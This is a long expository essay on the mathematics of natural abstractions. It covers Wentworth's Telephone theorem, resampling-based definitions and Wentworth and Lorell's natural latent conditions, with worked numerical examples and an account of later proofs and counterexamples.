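Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. The proof starts from the mutual information between M₀ and M_n, which can't rise from one layer to the next because M_{n+1} depends on M₀ only through M_n. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost no information. If a step loses none, then M_n and M_{n+1} give the same probabilities for M₀, whatever pair of values they take. So f_n(M_n) can be the list of those probabilities, P(M₀ | M_n).

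For the box of gas, the constraints are the conserved quantities: energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

The equation may hold only in the limit, which allows for information that no single message carries reliably. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut is off by about a millimetre. After twenty rounds there are about a million strings, and a typical one is several millimetres off. Their average length is still within about a millimetre of the original, however long the process continues. No quantity passes exactly from one generation to the next, but the averages of successive generations get closer together.

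This is one of the two theorems that Chan, Lang and Jenner proved in full in their 2023 review. They warned that summaries of the theorem often omit this loophole, making it seem that only exactly conserved quantities survive. In fact, the probability that f_n(M_n) equals f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) may be zero at every layer.

One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics "pretty tautological". The list of probabilities P(M₀ | M_n) obviously contains everything M_n reveals about M₀, and the theorem adds only that one can't go on losing information forever. This seems a fair description of what Wentworth proved. He hopes that quantities such as temperature and volume can replace the list of probabilities, but the theorem offers no general way to find them. It does suggest looking for quantities that match between neighbouring layers, which is far easier than calculating probabilities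 across a whole room.

### Short summaries and exponential families

Even a simple summary might leave the molecules with a complicated distribution. Someone who knows the temperature of the kettle still needs the probability of each arrangement of molecules compatible with that temperature. Wentworth hoped to show that these probabilities have a convenient form, so he generalised a 1930s theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois.

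The original theorem is about estimating unknown quantities θ from repeated independent measurements. For a hundred readings from a thermometer with normally distributed errors, the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares contain everything relevant to estimating the true temperature and the typical error. A thousand readings would need no more than these two numbers. The theorem is that a summary of fixed size exists, however many measurements there are, only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family:

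P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(u(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is a short list of features of one measurement, u(θ) gives their weights, h(x) does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The summary is the total of g(x) over all the measurements. For the thermometer, g(x) is the pair (x, x²). The theorem requires some technical conditions, including that θ does not affect which values are possible. This condition fails when the measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. The largest measurement is then a sufficient summary, even though the distribution is not in the exponential family.

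Independent repeated measurements are a poor model of a kitchen, because neighbouring cubes of air push on each other. Wentworth's generalisation of July 2021 allows the variables to differ and to interact, as long as each one interacts directly with only a few others. If each variable interacts directly with at most k others, and a summary of D numbers contains everything relevant to θ, the distribution must have the exponential form except for fewer than k²D variables. A circuit built from simple logic gates has k = 6, so if ten numbers summarised a circuit of a million gates, fewer than 360 gates could be exceptions.

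The proof compares two values of θ by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This turns a product over all the variables into a sum of terms, each involving only a few variables. If D numbers are enough to determine the sum, nearly all the terms must contribute to it through D running totals, and those totals are the features in the exponent.

Statistical mechanics has a well-known example of this form. For a gas at a fixed temperature, the probability of an arrangement of molecules with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant. An agent that stored abstractions in this form would need only a few features and weights. But the theorem assumes that a short summary exists, and it is about estimating parameters, whereas an abstraction has to relate one part of a system to another. In 2022 Wentworth tried to extend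 the theorem to relations between parts of a system, using the argument that he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner was mistaken. In 2023 he was still looking for a weaker version.

### Information that survives resampling

The Telephone theorem is inconvenient because each sequence of layers may produce a different summary. In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that uses the whole system at once. He starts by observing that good abstractions are redundant, meaning that one can learn them from many different places. For example, one can learn how fast a gear is turning from any sufficiently large patch of its metal, and then predict the average motion of every other patch.

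One can find the redundant information in a set of variables X₁, …, X_N by repeatedly picking one at random, discarding its value, and drawing a new value from its probability distribution given all the others. The amount of redundant information is the mutual information between the original state, X⁰, and the state after a very long run, X^∞. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, though they normally want the state to stop depending on its starting point as quickly as possible.

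When the procedure throws away one patch of the gear and redraws it, the new patch turns at the same speed as the rest, but its atoms jiggle differently. After many rounds, the jiggling everywhere is unrelated to the original, but the speed of rotation hasn't changed.

Redundancy has to be very high to last. Suppose one variable is a coin toss and the other is a written record of it. If the record is always right, either can be restored from the other indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, each round of resampling has about a 20 percent chance of corrupting the original result, and after a hundred rounds nothing remains of it. With many copies, the loss is slower. If there are N measurements of a stick of unknown length, each off by about a millimetre, the length drifts by about √(2T/N) millimetres over T rounds. The drift is about 0.014 millimetres with a million measurements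 and a hundred rounds, and about 14 millimetres with a hundred measurements and ten thousand rounds.

So the result depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth left that problem for a mathematician to resolve, and Chan, Lang and Jenner noted a year later that none had done so.

Wentworth's main claim is that very distant parts of the system are independent given the quantities the procedure conserves. His argument builds on the Telephone theorem, under which information that gets through a long series of layers must be computable from each layer on its own. When the procedure redraws part of one layer, the other layers still fix the value of that information, so the new values have to agree with it. The conserved quantities therefore include everything that travels far along any series of layers, and a single summary works for every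 series.

In December 2022 he added a definition that does not mention resampling. It defines the abstraction as the smallest latent variable Λ that makes all the parts of the system independent of one another. Knowing every part except one also makes the parts independent, trivially, because only one part is still uncertain. Since Λ is the smallest such variable, those known parts must already contain all of Λ. Discarding any one part therefore loses no information about Λ, so resampling conserves it.

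It is encouraging that such different definitions lead to the same information, but Chan, Lang and Jenner found only sketches of proofs for the claims about resampling and smallest latent variables. They also gave the example of a system of k unrelated numbers, each written down twice. All of its information survives resampling one variable at a time, though nobody would say it has good abstractions. Resampling several variables together would fix this, but then the theorist has to decide how many.

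A reader who had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor offered a different kind of counterexample. Three is surely a natural concept, but you can't learn that there are three things by examining only one of them.

### Which variables?

All these definitions apply only after someone has divided the system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider this a serious gap, because redescribing a system can create or remove shared information without physically changing it.

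Two particles lie on a line. Their midpoint is 10 centimetres to the left or right of a mark, with equal probability. Independently, and also with equal probability, the first particle is 2 centimetres to the left or right of the second. The first particle is therefore at −11, −9, 9 or 11 centimetres from the mark. Its position determines the position of the second, so the two positions share 2 bits, which is all the information in the system. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their midpoint and relative position, which are independent and share no information. Merging both particles into one variable would also remove the shared information, and adding copies of a variable would increase it.

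Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe provides "a very strong preferred way" to slice it up. Physical influences pass from each place to its neighbours, and an agent also senses the world roughly patch by patch, so it would make no sense to use variables that each mix the states of five distant patches. The contents of a patch can still be described in different ways, but the choice doesn't affect the theory. Giving velocities in miles per hour, or in some peculiar code, doesn't change how much information one patch carries about another.

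The reviewers were not persuaded. Physicists routinely describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it, which seems reasonable even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. Wentworth must therefore have a narrower idea of a reasonable description than physicists have, and he had not spelled it out. The reviewers also doubted that one can separate local from non-local redescriptions, because a long series of overlapping changes of variables can mix patches from opposite ends of the room even if each change mixes only neighbouring patches.

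Locality seems to exclude the most arbitrary descriptions, such as a variable that combines a molecule in the kettle with one in the neighbour's garden. But it does not settle how large the patches should be, and their size affects the answer. Wentworth's patches of gear contain about a hundred atoms each. At room temperature the atoms in a piece of iron jiggle at hundreds of metres per second, so the average over a hundred of them is still off by about twenty metres per second, which would hide the rotation of most gears. A patch a thousandth of a millimetre across contains nearly 10¹¹ atoms, and its average is accurate to within a millimetre per second. If the patch is as large as the gear, there is no second patch to compare it with. A theorist can detect this kind of problem by changing the patch size and checking whether the summary stays the same.

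Concepts that cover many separate things raise a further difficulty. Wentworth's example is the pencil. Pencils are a good abstraction because people can examine almost any pencil, learn that it has a graphite core inside wood, and apply this to all the others. The variables here are individual pencils, so, as one reader objected, somebody must have picked the pencils out of the world before the resampling could begin. The concept "tea" raises the same problem if one learns it by comparing tins of tea.

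The reader also wondered whose probabilities the procedure uses. If the universe contains no real randomness, the probabilities in the resampling are some observer's, and the abstractions may depend on that observer too. Wentworth says he does his calculations in a "God's eye" model of the world, in which agents can usefully measure only the natural abstractions. This position is coherent, but it again requires the theorist to supply the model.

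Physicists have met the same problem in quantum mechanics. Quantum Darwinism, a theory developed by Wojciech Zurek and others, explains why people agree about the positions of ordinary objects even though quantum states are easily disturbed. Light scattering off a chair carries a record of its position in every direction, so many observers can each look at a different part of the light and reach the same answer. A former student of Zurek's pointed out the similarity to Wentworth's redundant information. He and others use redundancy to define the "branches" of a quantum state, and their definition also depends on how the world is divided into parts. They divide it by spatial locality, one of the most basic constraints in physics. Their branches must stay the same under any operation within a single patch of space, but may change under operations that mix different patches. The parallel supports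 Wentworth's choice, though it does not show that the choice is enough to produce everyday concepts.

The same physicist mentioned another criterion, which does not involve distance. Most variables are useless for predicting their own future, because it depends on countless other details. A few have closed equations of motion, so their present values are enough to predict their later ones, at least as probabilities. The density, temperature and flow of a fluid have such equations, and for practical purposes one can treat everything else about the molecules as random. Wentworth's examples often satisfy this criterion too, but one of the reviewers recalled him saying that he was deliberately doing something different.

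The criterion favours the reviewers in the two-particle case. If the only forces are those between the particles, their centre of mass moves at a constant velocity however they interact, and their relative position follows an equation of its own. Neither particle's position can be predicted as well by itself. The best variables for predicting the future may therefore share no information at all, and a theory based on shared information needs a reason to prefer variables that do share it.

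### How large a summary is, and how a mind stores it

Abstractability requires summaries much smaller than the systems they describe. After the resampling argument of 2022, Wentworth wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven", although he acknowledged in the same passage that he had not yet addressed the size of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that size was the whole point. The Telephone theorem also holds for a chain that preserves everything. If a computer file passes through a thousand perfect copies, the information that survives is the entire file.

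Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed from his experience of physics that deterministic constraints would be few, and he now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". Whether the summaries are small therefore has to be checked in actual systems. His slides for a talk, also called *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, give a numerical example of a good case. They list the singular values of a covariance, which measure how strongly two sets of variables vary together along each of several independent directions. The first three are about 598,000, 121 and 0.19. One or two numbers would therefore capture nearly all of what these two sets share, but other systems might behave differently.

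The reviewers also noted that the theorems only measure information, which can be present in a form nobody can use. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled description of the kitchen contains exactly as much information as the original, but someone with only the scrambled version couldn't find the tea. Two minds might share all their information in this sense and still be unable to translate each other's concepts. Wentworth fully accepted the point and said it had been his main subject of work for the past month. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought a solution might need substantial changes to the theory, perhaps using a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation.

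### From infinite chains to finite distances

The theorems about chains and resampling describe what happens in an infinite limit, but people use their abstractions at moderate distances. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a metre away, but noise erases this detail and makes it irrelevant in another galaxy or after enough time has passed. Counting only what survives in the limit would therefore exclude most of the concepts that the theory should explain, including the kettle. Chan, Lang and Jenner are more interested in what happens in between. There might be distinct scales, each with a definite set of abstractions, or one level of description might change gradually into the next.

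Wentworth agreed here too. He had kept his proofs informal partly because he expected to replace the infinite versions and did not yet know how best to handle approximations. When the reviewers replied that most of the work probably still lay ahead, he admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

In May 2023 he found an exact result for finite systems. Suppose a system starts in a typical state X⁰ and is resampled for T rounds, with each variable depending only on its immediate neighbours in each round. Any regions of the final state that are at least 2T steps apart are then independent given X⁰. This is because influence spreads at most one step per round, so nothing that happens during the resampling can affect two such regions, and they share only X⁰.

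The result surprised Wentworth, who would have expected it to hold only approximately. A reader replied that it merely lets one ignore information that could never have been relevant. This objection has some merit, because X⁰ is a complete state of the system and no shorter than what it is supposed to summarise. Wentworth answered that resampling also destroys most of the information in X⁰, and that the useful summary is the part that still affects the final state. He had no proof that this part is small, and he described finding good approximations and efficient ways to store it as open problems. Even if he solved them, the summary would contain all the abstractions at a given scale, without separating the kettle from the tin.

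Wentworth and Lorell later took a more direct approach with their natural latent conditions, which apply to a finite number of variables and allow a measurable amount of error.

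## Testing whether a summary is a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. For example, if both study a gas in a sealed container, Alice may use its temperature to explain her measurements, while Bob uses a quantity she has never heard of. Alice would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. She cannot look inside Bob's model, so the guarantee has to hold for every latent he might be using.

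Two conditions give her this guarantee, and she can check both of them using only her own model.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and let Λ be a latent variable. Mediation is the condition that the chunks are conditionally independent given Λ. The approximation error is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the ones that would hold if mediation were exact:

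ε_med = D( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) ).

With two observables, this equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that each chunk still gives about the other to someone who knows Λ.

Redundancy is the condition that each chunk determines Λ by itself, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Its error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has examined one chunk, whichever of the two leaves more:

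ε_red = max( H(Λ | X₁), H(Λ | X₂) ).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, and the temperature of the gas very nearly does. Each chunk contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature. Because the molecules move chaotically, someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the exact state of the other.

Each condition excludes latents that the other allows. A constant such as "there is some gas here" is perfectly redundant, but it fails mediation because it doesn't explain why the two chunks are equally hot. The complete state of the first chunk mediates perfectly, because X₂ provides no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, but it fails redundancy because the second chunk doesn't determine it. A large mediation error therefore means that a latent leaves out something the observables share, and a large redundancy error means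 that it includes something at least one of them lacks.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ satisfies mediation and a latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. The two latents may belong to different agents.

The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Λ′. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, since otherwise learning one would reveal the other. So for each value of Λ, Λ′ has only one possible value.

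When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem limits how uncertain Λ′ can be for someone who knows Λ:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams of which variables depend on which and adding up the errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives it from standard inequalities instead, and we can follow that kind of argument in words. Suppose someone knows Λ but not Λ′. Their uncertainty about Λ′ is the part that seeing X₁ would remove plus the part that would remain.

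- The part that would remain is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone leaves no more uncertainty than that.
- The part that X₁ would remove is the information X₁ gives about Λ′. This can't be more than the information X₁ gives about X₂ and Λ′ together. By mediation, at most ε_med of that is about X₂. Someone who also knew X₂ would have at most ε_red of uncertainty about Λ′ left, so X₁ can add no more than ε_red.

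Adding these amounts gives the bound.

If Λ is a natural latent, every mediator determines it, because it is redundant. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator, with no information that any other mediator lacks. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. For example, whether the temperature is above or below 20 degrees is nearly redundant over the chunks of gas, and the temperature determines it. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in their labels, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* already gave approximate versions of all three results in July 2024.

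### What Alice can guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates, the theorem says that his determines hers. This is the guarantee she wanted.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice the guarantee. Alice doesn't know which mediator Bob uses. He might use X₁, the full state of the first chunk, which is a strange choice of concept but satisfies mediation. The guarantee then holds only if X₁ determines Alice's latent. Bob might instead use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it already had to mediate, it is natural.

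The converse depends on requiring Alice to be ready for every possible Bob. If she knew that he never used the raw state of a chunk as a concept, she might be able to translate other latents too. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they call their conditions the most general "absent further constraints".

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule in the first chunk, he can work out Alice's temperature, but she can't work out his latent from hers. Each can work out the other's latent only if both latents are natural.

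The theorem makes three assumptions about the agents:

1. They give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other parts of the world.
2. They agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, so the problem of choosing the low-level variables remains.
3. Bob's latent explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

The third assumption excludes many ordinary people. Someone who has noticed that the two chunks are usually about equally hot, but has never wondered why, may have no latent from which Alice could recover the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell reply in effect that people who build models normally try to explain such dependence. That seems right for scientists but less obviously right for people doing everyday tasks.

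### Carol's coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips.

The coin's bias mediates between the batches exactly, since the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the approximately redundant variable. Carol can compute it directly from the first batch, and she can nearly always infer it from the second, with doubt only when the coin is close to fair.

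On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the coin is close enough to fair to leave the median in doubt about 6 percent of the time, and in those cases the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. The first batch reveals its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

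Neither of these variables is a good natural latent by itself. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. The exact bias contains too much information instead. No finite number of flips can determine all of its infinitely many digits, so its redundancy error is infinite under the strict definition. Carol could compromise by recording only which tenth of the range the bias lies in, which leaves a redundancy error of about 0.3 bits and a mediation error of about 1 bit. Finer intervals would reduce the mediation error and increase the redundancy error.

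The redundancy of the bias depends heavily on grouping the flips into large batches. A single flip gives only 0.28 bits of information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant over individual flips, even though any 999 of 1,000 flips lead to almost the same estimate. For a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Little is lost by this grouping because, as *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out, redundancy over two or three groups is enough to establish that two agents' latents match.

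### Two noisy bits

A smaller example, which does not come from Wentworth and Lorell, shows a summary failing the test. Two cheap sensors each indicate whether a kettle is on. Each one shows "on" half the time, and they agree 90 percent of the time. Alice explains the agreement by a hidden bit, whether the kettle really is on, which each sensor independently gets wrong with probability a. The sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

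(1 − a)² + a² = 0.9,

which gives a ≈ 0.053.

The hidden bit accounts for all the dependence between the sensors, so its mediation error is zero. But someone who sees only one sensor has a 5.3 percent chance of being wrong about the kettle, which is an uncertainty of about 0.30 bits. Under the theorem, Bob's uncertainty about Alice's latent can therefore be up to 0.60 bits, whatever mediator he uses. This is a poor guarantee, because the latent contains only 1 bit. If Bob's latent is the reading of the first sensor, he will be wrong about Alice's hidden bit about 5.3 percent of the time.

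With better sensors that agree 99.9 percent of the time, the redundancy error falls to about 0.006 bits and the bound to about 0.012. Two cruder latents are available for comparison, a constant and a copy of the first sensor's reading:

| Latent | Mediation error, 90% agreement | Redundancy error, 90% agreement | Mediation error, 99.9% agreement | Redundancy error, 99.9% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
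| Constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Copy of the first sensor | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Hidden bit | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.006 |

All errors are in bits. The test has no natural threshold for passing, so whoever applies it has to decide how much error is acceptable. But none of these latents does well at 90 percent agreement.

### When a natural latent exists

Exact redundancy requires that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always be equal, which is a deterministic constraint between the observables. Exact mediation requires that the observables be independent given their shared value. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if a deterministic constraint accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

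If the observables X₁ and X₂ have finitely many values, you can look for a natural latent by drawing a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. You mark every cell that has a probability above zero, then connect marked cells that share a row or column. Each connected group is a block. A redundant variable can't change along a row, because X₁ stays the same there, or along a column, because X₂ does, so it has a single value throughout each block. The name of the block is therefore the largest redundant variable, and it is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent within every block.

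The two sensors can produce all four combinations of readings, so there is only one block and its name is a constant. A constant explains none of their agreement, so there is no exact natural latent. Nor is there one in any other case where noise makes every combination possible, unless the observables are completely independent.

*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this result with two older measures. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured how much information two people could extract from their separate observations and be certain of agreeing on, which is the entropy of the block's name. In 1975, Wyner measured how much information a latent must carry to mediate exactly. The mutual information of the observables always lies between these two amounts. For sensors that agree 90 percent of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, the mutual information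 is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits.

An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal, and a little noise makes them differ. If a perfect copy of a bit is replaced with a random bit 1 percent of the time, the mutual information between the original and the copy falls only from 1 bit to about 0.955, but the extractable information falls from 1 bit to zero. Any natural latent in a real kitchen will therefore be approximate, as Wentworth and Lorell expect.

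### Latents that the observables do not settle

Wentworth and Lorell call a looser kind of natural latent "stochastic", or random. A reader of their work gave the example of a cold bathroom, where the mirror may be foggy and a person may have goose pimples. Both depend on the temperature, and they are nearly independent given the temperature. If someone who has seen either the mirror or the person's skin would learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the other, then temperature is a stochastic natural latent over mirror and skin, even though neither reveals what the temperature is.

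Redundancy for random latents requires only that each observable give as much information about Λ as both together. The errors are I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), the information about Λ that each observable adds once the other is known. The observables need not determine Λ, so a random natural latent still qualifies with any amount of irrelevant noise attached.

This weakens the theorem considerably. The version for random latents requires Alice's and Bob's latents to be independent given the observables. Even then, it follows only that Alice's latent gives almost no information about the observables beyond what Bob's gives, not that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell used random latents in an earlier version of their paper and later complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout it. The September 2025 version uses deterministic latents.

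Random latents are easier to find in data, however, because a researcher can search for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. If every random natural latent came with a deterministic one, a researcher could search for the first kind and get the stronger guarantee of the second. This holds in the exact case, because the name of the block can always serve as the deterministic latent. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether it is cold enough for fog, provided fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

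### A proof that failed and its replacement

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for settling whether the same holds approximately. That August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". They argued that if a random latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic latent has errors of at most about 9ε.

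The first step of the proof was to resample the latent, which in the bathroom means drawing a new temperature from its distribution given the state of the mirror. Once the mirror's state is known, goose pimples give no further information about the new temperature, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The next step was to find the best possible latent at least as good as this one, and the last was to merge all the latent's values that led to the same predictions. The first step relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was meant to show that resampling could weaken the other redundancy condition only to a limited extent.

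Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to compete for the prize, but instead studied the proof in the hope of improving the bound. After about twenty hours, they found that the resampling step was wrong. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling could increase the error without limit. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proved a version of the step for a different measure of error, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This did not repair the original argument, which used KL divergence. The theorem about mediators and redundant variables is unaffected because its proof doesn't use resampling.

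In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Harwood and Gillen then searched for counterexamples to the conjecture itself by comparing the total error of the best random latent with that of the best deterministic one. For pairs of bits, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the random total. For variables with three values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. They came close to proving the conjecture for two fair bits.

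They also tried to prove the general case by using constants and copies as the deterministic latents, as in the table for the two sensors. One of these always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). A reader showed that constants and copies can't be enough by considering two strings of 2k bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet all three quantities equal k bits.

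In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture with the help of AI systems, in a form that the proof-checking language Lean could verify. For any two observables with finitely many values, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any random latent. Others soon reduced the factor to 96 and proved versions for any number of observables. The true factor is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

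The size of the factor matters in practice. If a researcher finds a random latent with a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.8 bits, a bound that may be too loose to be useful. A factor of 96 lowers the bound to less than 0.1 bits, and a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.002 bits.

The theorem also compares only total errors. The deterministic latent may, and sometimes must, have a larger mediation error than the random one. In the two-sensor example, suppose a random latent shows the first reading 1 percent of the time and a blank otherwise. Its mediation error is just below the 0.53 bits of a constant latent, and its redundancy error is less than 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error that low has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as much.

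### How much error noise forces

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how small the errors of a random latent can be. For any latent and any two observables,

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error. The first two terms on the right give the information in the latent beyond what the observables share, and the last term is the mediation error. For the hidden bit behind the two sensors, the right side is 0.87 − 0.53 + 0 = 0.34 bits, or 0.17 for each sensor.

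The best possible trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error has a simple formula when X₁ and X₂ are numbers with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ, such as two imprecise measurements of the same length. A latent that mediates exactly must have a redundancy error of at least ½·log₂(1 + ρ) for one of the measurements. At a correlation of 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits and this minimum is 0.42 bits. Leaving 0.05 bits of the shared information unexplained lowers the minimum to 0.26 bits. The larger of the two errors can be made as small as about 0.16 bits.

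Better measurements make this worse. As the correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error of an exact mediator rises towards half a bit, and the best balanced error rises to about 0.21 bits. Both errors drop to zero only when the correlation is exactly 1. They rise because more precise measurements agree to more decimal places, so the latent has to specify more places, and each measurement alone leaves the last of these uncertain.

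The same half bit appears with a biased coin or die. Seeing a second long batch of flips after the first doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate of the bias. Halving the variance adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. So even by the looser standard, the exact bias never becomes a perfect natural latent.

A half-bit error matters less as the shared information grows. Carol's batches of 1,000 flips share 3.9 bits, and batches of a million would share nearly 9. With the two sensors, unlike with measurements of a length, the error of the hidden bit goes to zero as their agreement approaches 100 percent. Whether a kettle is on can therefore come much closer to being a natural latent than its exact temperature can. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* suggests that this may be part of why language and the genetic code use discrete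 symbols.

### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) shows that nearly the same predictions do not always lead to nearly the same natural latents.

In their counterexample, X₁ is a random million-bit message sent down a channel, and X₂ is the channel's output. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, which would make the output equal the input. She assigns a probability of only 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, in which case the output is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken, and assigns the same 1 in 2⁵⁰ probability to it working.

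The message is a natural latent for Alice, because she is almost certain that both ends of the channel contain it. Bob believes the two ends are almost certainly independent, so an empty latent is natural for him. Both latents have errors of only about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information and Bob's contains none.

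Some readers doubted that this is a defect. A short scientific paper can settle which of two theories of the brain is right, and a researcher who reads it may well divide the brain into different parts afterward. Similarly, 50 bits of evidence would turn Alice's view of the channel into Bob's, and it seems reasonable that her concepts should change too. Another reader expected such jumps, like phase transitions, but hoped they would be rare. The counterexample doesn't show how often ordinary minds differ in this way. Two people who grew up in different towns have different evidence, but it rarely makes one of them certain of something the other thinks practically impossible.

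Wentworth and Lorell found a partial remedy by using a different latent, built by resampling each observable once. Its errors are comparable to those of the best possible latent. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the message, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent would imply. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell extended this to a general bound, which they called mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

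The problem was still open when the 2025 paper appeared. Participants in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper agreed that its theorems do not always hold when the agents agree only approximately on the observables. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, does hold in that case. One could also assume that the environment has one true distribution and that both agents look for latents that, as far as they can tell, are natural under it.

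One reader doubted that a realistic agent would look for a single latent in such a case. People who take two incompatible theories seriously usually keep each theory's concepts separate and try to find out which theory is right. Alice and Bob could do the same, with one latent for a working channel and another for a broken one. They would then share both latents and disagree only about which one applies.

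## From one summary to a list of separate objects

A natural latent over the air in a kitchen is a single quantity, its temperature. To choose a drink, a person needs a list with separate entries, such as a kettle, a tin of tea and a jar of coffee. Wentworth believes that the world provides such a list because natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. On this view, a rough indication picks out exactly one, so somebody could point at the tin, say "tea", and be understood without defining it. Wentworth accepts that people may write down slightly different definitions of snow, and that some distinguish more kinds of snow than others. But he denies that two people's intuitive concepts of snow could be different and still be arbitrarily close.

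### Gaps between abstractions and gaps between values

The discreteness claim concerns gaps between different abstractions, such as temperature and pressure. It doesn't imply gaps between the values of a single abstraction. Temperature can take any value in a range, and so can the bias of a coin or die, yet Wentworth and Lorell use both as examples of natural latents. So a world could contain just a few natural latents, all very different, and still have no categories.

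A variable with separate values can still have close neighbours. "Warmer than 20 degrees" is either true or false, but it is very similar to "warmer than 20.1 degrees". Neither is a natural latent over the air in the kitchen, because each leaves most of the shared temperature unexplained.

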